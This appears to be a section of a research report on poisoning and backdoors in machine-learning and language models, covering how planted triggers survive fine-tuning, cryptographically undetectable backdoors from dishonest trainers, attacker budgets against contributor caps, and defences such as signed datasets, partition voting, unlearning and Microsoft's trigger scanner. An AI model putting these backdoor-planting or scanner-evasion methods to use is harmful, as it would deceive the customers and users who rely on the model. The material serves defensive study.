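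A provider could have another model check whether users' feedback is sound. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected cases in which a model fixed a mistake only after seeing a user's feedback. They then asked a second model, acting as judge, to choose between the corrected answer and one that still contained the mistake. In cases built with deliberate errors, the judge chose the corrected answer 55 or 81 per cent of the time, depending on which model had written the answers. In real conversations it did so 34 or 54 per cent of the time, but these figures are less reliable because the automatic labels for the correct answer agreed poorly with human checkers. Even at the better rates, a judge that could overrule users would discard many useful corrections. The study covered only honest feedback, so it doesn't show how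 many hostile ratings a judge would catch.

### What a fine-tuned model inherits

A customer that fine-tunes a base model can read its own examples and, if the model is openly published, inspect its parameters. But the customer rarely sees the data the base model was trained on, so the fine-tuned model can inherit contamination even if the customer's own data is clean. In the experiments on persistence, some planted behaviour survived later training and some faded.

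A simple model shows why fine-tuning may leave a backdoor alone. Suppose the model adds up features of the input, each multiplied by a weight, and turns the total into a probability $\hat{y}_i$ for example $i$. Training changes the weight $w_j$ of feature $j$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_j} = \sum_i (\hat{y}_i - y_i)\, x_{ij}$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer and $x_{ij}$ is the strength of the feature in that example. If feature $j$ is a trigger that never occurs in the customer's data, every $x_{ij}$ is zero and the weight stays exactly as it was.

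Clean text in the original training data doesn't dilute a rare trigger, for much the same reason. A planted preference for one airline is easier to correct, for example if a travel company fine-tunes the model on booking conversations that often mention airlines. But many features share the same weights in a large network, so training on unrelated text can still weaken a backdoor.

A dishonest supplier of base models could do more than an outsider who poisons data, because it can change the network itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that anyone can convert a neural network into one that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under the usual kind of further training. The new network has one more layer and is larger only by a constant factor.

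The idea is to store information redundantly. Suppose a network keeps three copies of the number 5 and uses the middle value. If one copy becomes 5.1, the middle value is still 5. Ordinary training calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly while the others stayed fixed. Here the error wouldn't change, so training doesn't move any of the copies.

A customer would soon notice a model that learned nothing from its data, so to go undetected, a supplier would have to protect only the backdoor and let the rest of the network learn. Goldwasser and colleagues report that most natural versions of one of their backdoors resist training in this way. Their theorem applies to training the existing weights, so it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor survives if a customer replaces part of the network or adds layers.

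### A customer's own fine-tuning data

A customer can also contaminate its model through its own fine-tuning set, for example if a freelancer wrote false answers or a copied web page contained them. This usually harms only that customer and the people who use its model. The customer has the most control over this kind of contamination, since it chose the examples and can read them.

The closest evidence is the test in which Hillel and colleagues placed false answers directly in the training data. For a customer, this would be like one contributor supplying 200 of 2,000 examples and almost completely changing what the model says on the chosen subject. The experiment used ratings as training data and covered only a few subjects, so a customer that fine-tunes on ordinary questions and answers might get a different result. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest that far fewer than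 200 examples could plant a backdoor.

The provider would struggle to find this kind of contamination because it doesn't know the customer's products or rules. Its staff can't tell a false refund period from a correct one, and a test of general ability wouldn't reveal the error either. The customer could easily find it if they thought to ask the finished model about refunds.

### A joint model from pooled records

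When an organisation contributes contaminated data to pooled training, the victims are the other organisations in the pool and the people whose cases their models decide. Each organisation can see its own records, the training code and how the joint model performs on its validation data. It can decide what to contribute and whether to accept the joint model. No party sees another's records, and the central server can run inside secure hardware that hides the records from the server's operator too. This hardware can prove that the agreed code ran, but not that the records were true. Microsoft links the paper by Hayes and Ohrimenko to Confidential AI, a project meant to let several organisations train models on sensitive data in this way.

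Hayes and Ohrimenko tested how well a dishonest party could create false links, like the one in their mortgage example, by altering its own records. Each link connects an attribute, such as being a single man, to a label, such as failing to repay a credit card. The researchers divided each of three datasets among ten parties and averaged the results over 50 random divisions. The table shows the share of validation records with the chosen attribute to which the joint model assigned the attacker's label.

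| Data | False link | No contamination | 5% of pooled records contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card customers | Single men and failure to repay | 11% | 23% |
| Personal records | One race and a low level of education | 0% | 22% |
| Newsgroup posts | The word "Computer" and baseball | 0% | 37% |
| Newsgroup posts | The word "BMW" and baseball | 0% | 38% |

These effects are moderate, and most single men still received the same kind of prediction as before. But a bank using the credit card model would have judged about twice as many of them likely to default.

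The researchers tried three simple checks. The first measured accuracy separately for each label. It showed a clear drop for the attacker's label when 10 per cent of the pool was contaminated, but the drop faded at lower rates, and accuracy per label varied too much in the newsgroup data for the check to be useful there. The second left out one party at a time, trained on the rest and tested the model on the missing party's records. It couldn't distinguish the attacker from honest parties when contaminated records made up 1 to 8 per cent of the training set.

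The third check compared how often an attribute occurred in each pair of parties' data. It detected nothing when the attacker had altered 1 per cent of its own records, but gave a strong signal above 5 per cent. This is more encouraging than the paper suggests, because with ten equal parties, an attacker must alter half of its own records to contaminate 5 per cent of the pool. The check would therefore probably have exposed the attack on the personal records. But it worked because the researchers had divided one dataset at random, which made the honest parties alike. Real banks have different customers, so an honest bank in a university town would also stand out. The check also suits tables of records better than text, where most words are rare.

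### Hiding the source from the model

Hayes and Ohrimenko propose a defence that doesn't need to know which party is dishonest or which attribute it has chosen. It trains two models against each other. The first, $f$, makes the predictions that customers want. The second, $g$, sees only those predictions and tries to guess which party supplied each record. Training looks for

$$\min_{\theta_f}\,\max_{\theta_g}\; c\,L_g - L_f$$

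where $L_f$ is high when $f$ predicts the labels well, $L_g$ is high when $g$ guesses the parties well, and $c$ sets the balance between the two. The researchers used $c = 3$. The first model must therefore be accurate without giving away the source of a record. A false link that exists only in one party's data gives the source away, so training pushes it out.

The paper's theoretical argument assumes that the party $Q$ fully determines the contamination $Z$. If the model's output $F$ is independent of $Q$, it must also be independent of $Z$, because any information about $Z$ is also information about $Q$.

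In the experiments, the method substantially reduced the false link in all three datasets without lowering accuracy. On the personal records, the result was close to that of a model trained only on a victim's own data, whatever share of the records was contaminated. A variant of the method still weakened the link when the attacker controlled seven of the ten parties.

When honest parties' data differ, the defence may also remove real patterns that occur in only one party's data, such as a single hospital's records of a rare disease. Hayes and Ohrimenko tested for this by giving each of nine parties the records of people in different occupations. Accuracy fell only from 71.5 to 70.9 per cent, but the average may hide a larger loss on a small group, as with strict filtering. They acknowledge that a model which is both fully accurate and fully independent of which party supplied the data may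 not exist, and that training may not find it if it does.

### A dishonest trainer

When a customer outsources training, the provider itself could also plant a backdoor. The customer can measure the model's accuracy and sometimes receives all its parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues studied whether this access is enough to reveal a backdoor.

In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell these alterations to applicants. The bank would lose money on the loans, but the model would still appear accurate on any random sample of ordinary applications.

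Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as two procedures. One trains a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and produces a key. The other takes any input $x$ and the key and returns a nearby input $x'$ with the opposite result, $\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test $D$ that runs in a reasonable time,

$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\right|$$

is negligible, where $h$ is a classifier from honest training. In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than guessing.

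The researchers' first result covers customers who can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. It applies to any training method but assumes that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption, though nobody has proved it. The provider adds a small hidden check that makes the model behave differently when the input contains a valid digital signature. Only someone with the key can produce a signature, so a customer could send inputs for years without triggering the backdoor. Seeing inputs that other people had used to trigger it wouldn't help the customer make a new one. The researchers did not try to hide the check from someone who reads the model's parameters.

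The second result covers customers who have everything, including the parameters and the training data. It is far stronger, but it applies only to two kinds of simple network with a single hidden layer. One of them computes

$$h(x) = \text{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\right)\right)$$

Training sets the weights $w_i$, while the numbers in $g_i$ are random and never change. If the provider chooses those numbers so that adding the key to the input shifts every cosine by half a cycle, every term changes sign, which reverses the decision. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, someone would have to solve mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard for any practical computer and are building the next generation of encryption on them. The provider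 can run the agreed method on the agreed data and cheat only in its choice of random numbers.

Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the backdoor's key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can find changes to the input that work at least as well. The bank still couldn't prove tampering, but the provider's key would be worth less to buyers.

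Bogdanov and colleagues built a different kind of backdoor that gives the trainer a real advantage. It produces pairs of different inputs that the network treats as almost the same, which could help someone disguise a forbidden item as a permitted one. The method works for networks of any depth under three conditions. The first layer must be random and fixed, and must compress $n$ input numbers into a smaller set of $m$. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Even with unlimited computing power, no test can then detect the backdoor with an advantage over guessing greater than roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$.

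That guarantee is strong only with extreme compression. Ignoring some smaller factors, an advantage of at most 1 per cent requires $n$ to be 10,000 times $m$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so the first layer would have to reduce it to about 15. The researchers tested the method on small pictures of clothing as a proof of concept, not on a commercial model.

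For language models, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows how a trainer could hide a backdoor even from someone who reads the parameters. This works after any training method, as long as the trainer then scrambles the model's workings in an obfuscation step. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the necessary cryptography is far too slow for practical use and that honestly trained models would need the same scrambling. The theorem doesn't apply to a customer that receives an ordinary model.

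All these results concern a trainer that tampers with the model or its random numbers, so they don't prove that an outsider's poisoned data is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning would probably fail their strict definition of undetectability, because existing detectors find traces of it. Qi and colleagues' attacks show that an outsider can still defeat those detectors in practice. For customers, the main consequence is that checks on a finished model can't rule out a backdoor planted by a capable and dishonest trainer.

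The customer can reduce the risk by controlling more of the training. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the provider ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training alone, and the arrangement is much harder to make when the customer is paying for the provider's expertise as well as its computers. The proof covers only the calculation, so a provider could prove that it trained the model correctly on a dataset that an outsider had already contaminated.

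## Tracing data to its source, limiting its influence and repairing a model

A provider that can't recognise poisoned data by its content can still record where each item came from, limit any one contributor's influence, and keep what it would need to undo the damage. It has to start before an attack, because it usually can't reconstruct the records afterwards.

### Signed datasets

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, a Microsoft system adapted from one that authenticates photographs and videos. The creator of a dataset computes its hash, puts the hash and a description of the dataset in a short file called a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate authority, the kind of organisation that vouches for websites, confirms whose key it is. Before training, the model's developer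 checks the signature, recomputes the hash from the data and compares it with the one in the manifest, which reveals any change since the signing.

VAMP can divide a large dataset into blocks and hash each one. The developer can then check the blocks in parallel, or check each batch of examples just before the model trains on it.

Manifests can also point to one another. A fine-tuned model's manifest points to the base model's manifest, which points to the manifests of its datasets and training software. Anyone with the manifests can trace a customer's model back to the original data, and a provider can use them to find every model built on a bad dataset.

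Stokes and colleagues add a public ledger that records the order in which manifests appeared. A signature's date comes from the signer's own clock, which a dishonest signer can set to any time. With the ledger, someone who breaks in later can't pass off a new manifest as an old one.

Stokes and colleagues assume that VAMP's own computers and software are secure, as are the certificate authorities. A thief with the creator's private key could sign poisoned data, and the signature would be valid. More importantly, the system protects data only from the moment of signing. A stranger's false comment under a web article would already be in the dataset when its creator signed it, and the hash would then protect the comment from alteration too. In their conclusion, Stokes and colleagues claim to mitigate "one class of data poisoning attacks", which is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

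| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The data hasn't changed since someone computed the hash | Whether the data was sound at that time |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key approved the data | Whether the holder is honest, and still the only one with the key |
| Dataset version | Which items a particular model trained on | Which of them did harm |
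| Contributor record | Which account, website or seller supplied an item | Who is behind the account and what they want |
| Ledger entry | Which manifest came first | Whether the manifest's description is true |

A known source may still be hostile, or become hostile later. If the hacked oil futures website in Marshall and colleagues' example signed its prices automatically, the attackers' false prices would carry a valid signature.

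### Records for each item

In their 2019 review questions, Marshall and colleagues ask engineers whether they control additions to and deletions from their training data, who can contribute to it, and whether they could trace a problem to the point where it entered the dataset. To trace a problem this way, a provider needs a record for each item, not just a signature for the whole file.

Such records would add about 2 per cent to the space taken up by the text of the roughly 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix. A hash of the shorter kind that VAMP uses is 32 bytes long, so the hashes would take up about 100 gigabytes. Another 32 bytes per document for the source and date would double that. The text itself comes to roughly 10 terabytes, at 840 tokens per document and four bytes per token.

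Deciding who counts as the source is harder. A web page's address identifies the site, but a person who comments on the page may have no connection with the site's owner, so a provider would have to record comments separately during extraction. User account records are also personal data, which a provider may have to delete on request under data protection law.

### Caps on each contributor

Once a provider knows who supplied what, it can limit each contributor's share of the data. This limits how far an attacker can shift a running mean, but it works less well against backdoors, which seem to depend more on the number of poisoned items than on their proportion. In a dataset of ten million items, a cap of 0.1 per cent still lets one contributor supply 10,000.

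A cap against backdoors should therefore be a number. If an attack needs $P$ poisoned items and each account may supply $c$, the attacker needs at least

$$A = \left\lceil \frac{P}{c} \right\rceil$$

accounts, where the brackets mean rounding up. To get 250 documents past a cap of five, an attacker would need 50 accounts. This helps only if accounts are hard to get. Fifty free email accounts cost an attacker very little, whereas fifty paying business customers with a year of ordinary use would be expensive to fake.

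A cap therefore suits reports and ratings better than web text. Someone who leaves one comment on each of 250 websites never reaches a per-website cap. A cap also discards honest data from large contributors. A provider that limited every website to a few thousand pages would lose most of Wikipedia. If the provider exempted Wikipedia, an attacker could use the short-lived edits that Carlini and colleagues described.

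### Many models and a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provably limits how much each training item can influence a prediction. The method splits the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and returns the answer with the most votes. Each item belongs to one part, so adding a poisoned item can change at most one vote.

The part an item joins must depend only on the item itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after division by $k$. If they used an item's position in the file instead, an attacker could change all the classifiers by inserting one picture at the beginning, which would move every other picture to a different part. Levine and Feizi also sort the items within each part and fix the random numbers used in training, so that the same data always produces the same classifier.

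Suppose the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$. At worst, a poisoned item takes one vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The answer therefore can't change if the attacker adds no more than

$$\bar{\rho} = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

items. The brackets mean rounding down, and $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner.

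With 250 parts and a vote of 180 to 60, no set of 59 poisoned items can overturn the answer, however well the attacker disguises them. An altered item counts twice, because altering it removes the old version and adds a new one, possibly in another part. The answer is therefore safe against 29 altered items. If ties go to the winner, these limits rise to 60 and 30.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't mislead classifiers trained on clean data.

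### What the vote costs in accuracy

Each classifier sees only a fraction of the data, so it makes more mistakes. The last column of the table gives the number of items that can be added or removed while the system still provably gets half of the test images right.

| Images | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Items tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
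| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

The method works well on handwritten digits, which a classifier can learn from a few dozen examples. It does much worse on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, 92 per cent of which Qi and colleagues' ordinary classifier, with a different design and no protection, got right. Splitting 50,000 photographs into 250 parts leaves 200 in each, or about 20 per class. A classifier trained on one part is right only 35 per cent of the time, so a vote as clear as 180 to 60 would be unusual on this data. Using more parts raises the highest possible guarantee, $k/2$, but on the photographs it lowered both the accuracy and the number of poisoned items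 the system could tolerate.

If a classifier needs $m$ examples to be reliable, a dataset of $N$ items can be split into $N/m$ parts, and a vote among classifiers trained on those parts can tolerate at most about $N/2m$ poisoned items. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets a better guarantee by using each item in several classifiers, but such refinements may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on what any defence can achieve. If the conjecture is true, partitioning is already within a constant factor of that limit, as long as the classifiers learn from as little data as possible. Further progress would then depend mostly on classifiers that need fewer examples.

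The method loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only the labels. Every classifier can then learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need splitting. With 250 parts on CIFAR-10, this version was 90.3 per cent accurate and tolerated 124 changed labels for half of the test images. It suits a company that takes its own photographs and pays outsiders to label them, but not a spam filter that learns from user reports, because spammers write the messages as well as the false reports.

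All these results concern classifiers that choose from a short list. Chatbots write free text, which is harder to put to a vote, and the provider would have to run every model for every question. Still, the guarantee assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned item is enough to control the vote of the model trained on that part of the data, and language models seem harder to change. If each of 50 models needed 250 poisoned documents, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment, an attacker would have to get 6,500 documents into the right parts to control a majority of 26 votes. However, each model would have trained on only a fiftieth of the text.

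A provider could also assign data to parts by contributor instead of by item. Each account could then change only one vote, however many items it sent, so 59 hostile accounts could not overturn the 180 to 60 result. The provider would still have to make it hard for one person to open 60 accounts.

### Going back to a clean version

Marshall and colleagues ask engineers whether they can quarantine hostile data, retrain the affected models and return to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version is the fastest, and OpenAI could do it quickly with GPT-4o because it still had the previous model.

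An older version helps only if it predates the contamination. Suppose a provider has kept two years of weekly models, 104 in all, and learns of a planted error. It can find the first bad week in at most seven tests by checking the middle model, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This assumes that the error stayed in every later model and that the test can reveal it. In the agent experiments, the largest models showed the backdoor much more often after fine-tuning, so the provider might have to fine-tune each model before testing it.

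Next the provider has to find the data responsible. If it has kept dataset versions, it can compare the data from the first bad week with the data from the week before. To narrow the search, it can use influence functions, which estimate how much a model's output would change if a particular example were left out of training. *Delta-Influence* (2024) applies them to removing poisoned data.

When an outsourced trainer turns out to be malicious, Marshall and colleagues advise against trusting either the model or any training data the trainer supplied. Unless the customer has kept its own copy of the data, it then has no model or data it can trust.

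### Retraining without the poison

Retraining from scratch on clean data is the most reliable repair, but it requires the provider to find nearly all the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1 per cent of the training data. Retraining didn't get rid of the harmful effects, even when they first removed 80 per cent of the manipulated data. In a dataset of 50,000 items, that would leave 100 poisoned ones. The new model learns the same trigger again from the poison that remains (Schoepf and Foster, 2024, *Potion*).

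This fits the earlier finding that a fairly constant number of poisoned items can be enough. If an attacker has supplied 500 and needs 100, the provider must find more than 400. It might find a few by their content and the rest through its records, which can link one bad item to its contributor, then to everything else from that account and perhaps to other accounts that joined on the same day. A provider without such records can remove only the items it recognises.

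That is why the records must go back to the start. Web pages and images change or disappear, so a provider that kept only their addresses couldn't rebuild what it trained on, let alone find out who had supplied it.

Retraining takes less computation with partition aggregation, since each item affects only one classifier. If the data is split into 250 parts, removing one item means retraining one classifier on 0.4 per cent of the data. If the poison is spread over every part, the provider has to retrain every classifier.

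### Unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of certain data from a model without retraining it from scratch. The idea came from privacy law, under which people can ask companies to delete their data. A company handling such a request knows exactly which data to remove, but after an attack it has usually identified only some of the contaminated data.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk et al. (2025) see some signs that unlearning could remove poison with less computation than retraining, but conclude that the methods aren't yet "ready for prime time" and currently offer limited benefit over retraining. They also warn that relying on too few kinds of tests can create false confidence.

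*MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning in the easier case where the model's owner has already identified all the poison. The results still varied widely with the type of attack and its settings. In one test on CIFAR-10, the unlearning method PGU could no longer maintain the model's accuracy when the number of deliberately mislabeled training images rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

Selective Synaptic Dampening weakens the parameters that matter most for the data to be removed. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed a backdoor based on a small image patch, although the researchers had identified only 10 per cent of the manipulated data. This probably worked because all the poisoned images shared one trigger, so a tenth of them was enough to show which parameters to weaken. The method might work less well on poisoned items with less in common. Weakening parameters also harms the rest of the model.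 Schoepf and Foster report an average accuracy loss of 5.68 per cent for this method and 1.41 per cent for their improved version.

Attackers can also target the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who contribute data chosen to make unlearning much slower, then ask the company to delete it. Each deletion request therefore uses more computing power, even if the model's accuracy never suffers.

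### Repair with many customers

A provider that repairs a contaminated base model also has to repair every model fine-tuned from it. Suppose 2,000 customers each have a model fine-tuned from the same base model, and each fine-tuning run took four hours on one processor. After retraining the base model, which could itself be very expensive, the provider would need another 8,000 processor-hours to repeat the fine-tuning. With 100 processors, this would take a little over three days.

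Getting the data and having customers repeat their tests may be harder than the computing. The provider needs each customer's examples and training settings, which it may have promised to delete. The new models will also answer somewhat differently, so customers that had tested and approved the old ones have to test again, which might take a bank or a hospital months. Until then, the provider has to choose between leaving a contaminated model in use and switching off a service that customers depend on.

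Manifests that point back to the base model would at least give the provider a complete list of affected customers. Without that list, it would have to warn every customer or search its files for models that might have used the bad version.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

A customer that downloads a finished model often has no records to check, so it has to examine the model itself. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues published a scanner for this purpose in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner relies on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. The researchers found that models with a backdoor often reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

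The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It repeats this 510 times with different settings. It then looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the output, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. These pieces are the candidate triggers. Next, the scanner puts each candidate in front of a few simple questions and calculates a score:

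$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p) + \delta L_{ent}(x,p) + \zeta L_{div}(x,p)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, $P$ is the set of questions, and the Greek letters set the weight of each term. A real trigger should score low because the model processes it almost separately from the question (measured by $L_{attn}$), its next words become more predictable (which lowers $L_{ent}$), and the model's usual answer becomes unlikely (which lowers $L_{div}$).

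The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and compares the model's answers with and without each one. Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest models tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

The researchers tested 47 models with backdoors and 13 without. In 41 of the 47, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88 per cent, and raised no false alarms on the clean models. It missed the other five because the trigger didn't stand out in the repeated text or didn't make the top ten. The scanner found all 12 backdoors in one model family but only four of six in another. Two other recent scanners found fewer backdoors in the same models.

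The other six models wrote insecure code when the trigger was present. The scanner counted a model as backdoored if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of insecure code, and it detected five of the six. In one of the five, the trigger it found worked even though it looked nothing like the real one.

### How far the detection rates apply

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were as high as 20 per cent, the scanner would have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no alarm on 13 models. The rate matters a great deal for a public library of models. If 10 of 10,000 models had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean ones, it would find about 9 of the 10 but also flag about 100 clean models, so most alarms would be false.

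The scanner's search for triggers needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does. The researchers say this of the scanner as a whole, but its last step uses one test for fixed answers and another for insecure code. A backdoor that made a model recommend a particular bank would need a third test, and someone would have to anticipate that behavior to write it.

The backdoors in the experiments also came from fine-tuning, where poisoned examples can make up much of the data. It isn't clear that a model would reproduce a few hundred poisoned documents from the billions in its initial training data. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current ones. Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that customers reach only through a provider's service. The company recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

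Some triggers may not be pieces of text that a scanner can find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and only one result was related to Harry Potter, a question about a book title that wouldn't have set off the backdoor. They tested the scanner's basic idea with their own, simpler way of sampling, so the full scanner might do better, though it would still have no fixed phrase to find. *MetaBackdoor*, by Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, describes a trigger that depends on the positions of tokens in the input and doesn't change the text, so a search for suspicious phrases would probably miss it.

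### The TrojAI programme

The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years on the same problem in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. NIST hosted a public leaderboard, and research teams competed to find backdoors in models the organisers had prepared. Reese and colleagues don't give an overall detection rate in the executive summary of the final report, but they explain where the two main approaches worked.

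One approach looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison. Its results get much worse on large models, where a backdoor changes too little to stand out. Trigger inversion, the other approach, searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the competition, particularly as the models grew larger. Techniques that worked on images often failed on text and needed considerable work to adapt.

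Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about large language models, where the number of possible inputs makes the traditional methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Microsoft published its scanner less than two weeks after the date of this report. It uses a form of trigger inversion that gets the model to reproduce likely triggers, which avoids searching every possible input. Its results suggest that finding simple backdoors isn't hopeless, but they don't contradict the warning about triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation.

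In 2022 the programme extended its work to removing backdoors. Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. The methods they tried can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. A customer that finds a backdoor in a downloaded model would therefore be safer replacing the model than trying to clean it.

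### What official guidance asks for

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body test models before using them in critical systems. They also recommend combining careful data sourcing, provenance checks, filters on the running model and continuous monitoring, since no single safeguard is enough.

In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in the US and abroad issued an information sheet on AI data security. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, the sheet advises federal agencies, infrastructure owners and companies to verify the provenance of data when they collect it and to check its quality. Provenance checks would help against replaced files and expired web domains. Quality checks are less promising against a deliberate attack, because poisoned text has often passed them.

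NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks gives providers and customers a common vocabulary but, like the CISA sheet, doesn't impose legal duties. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to have suitable protection against data poisoning and manipulated pre-trained components. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve such attacks, but the article doesn't prescribe a method. A bank that bought a fine-tuned model would therefore have reason to ask its provider for the manifests, the contributor records and a plan for replacing the model.
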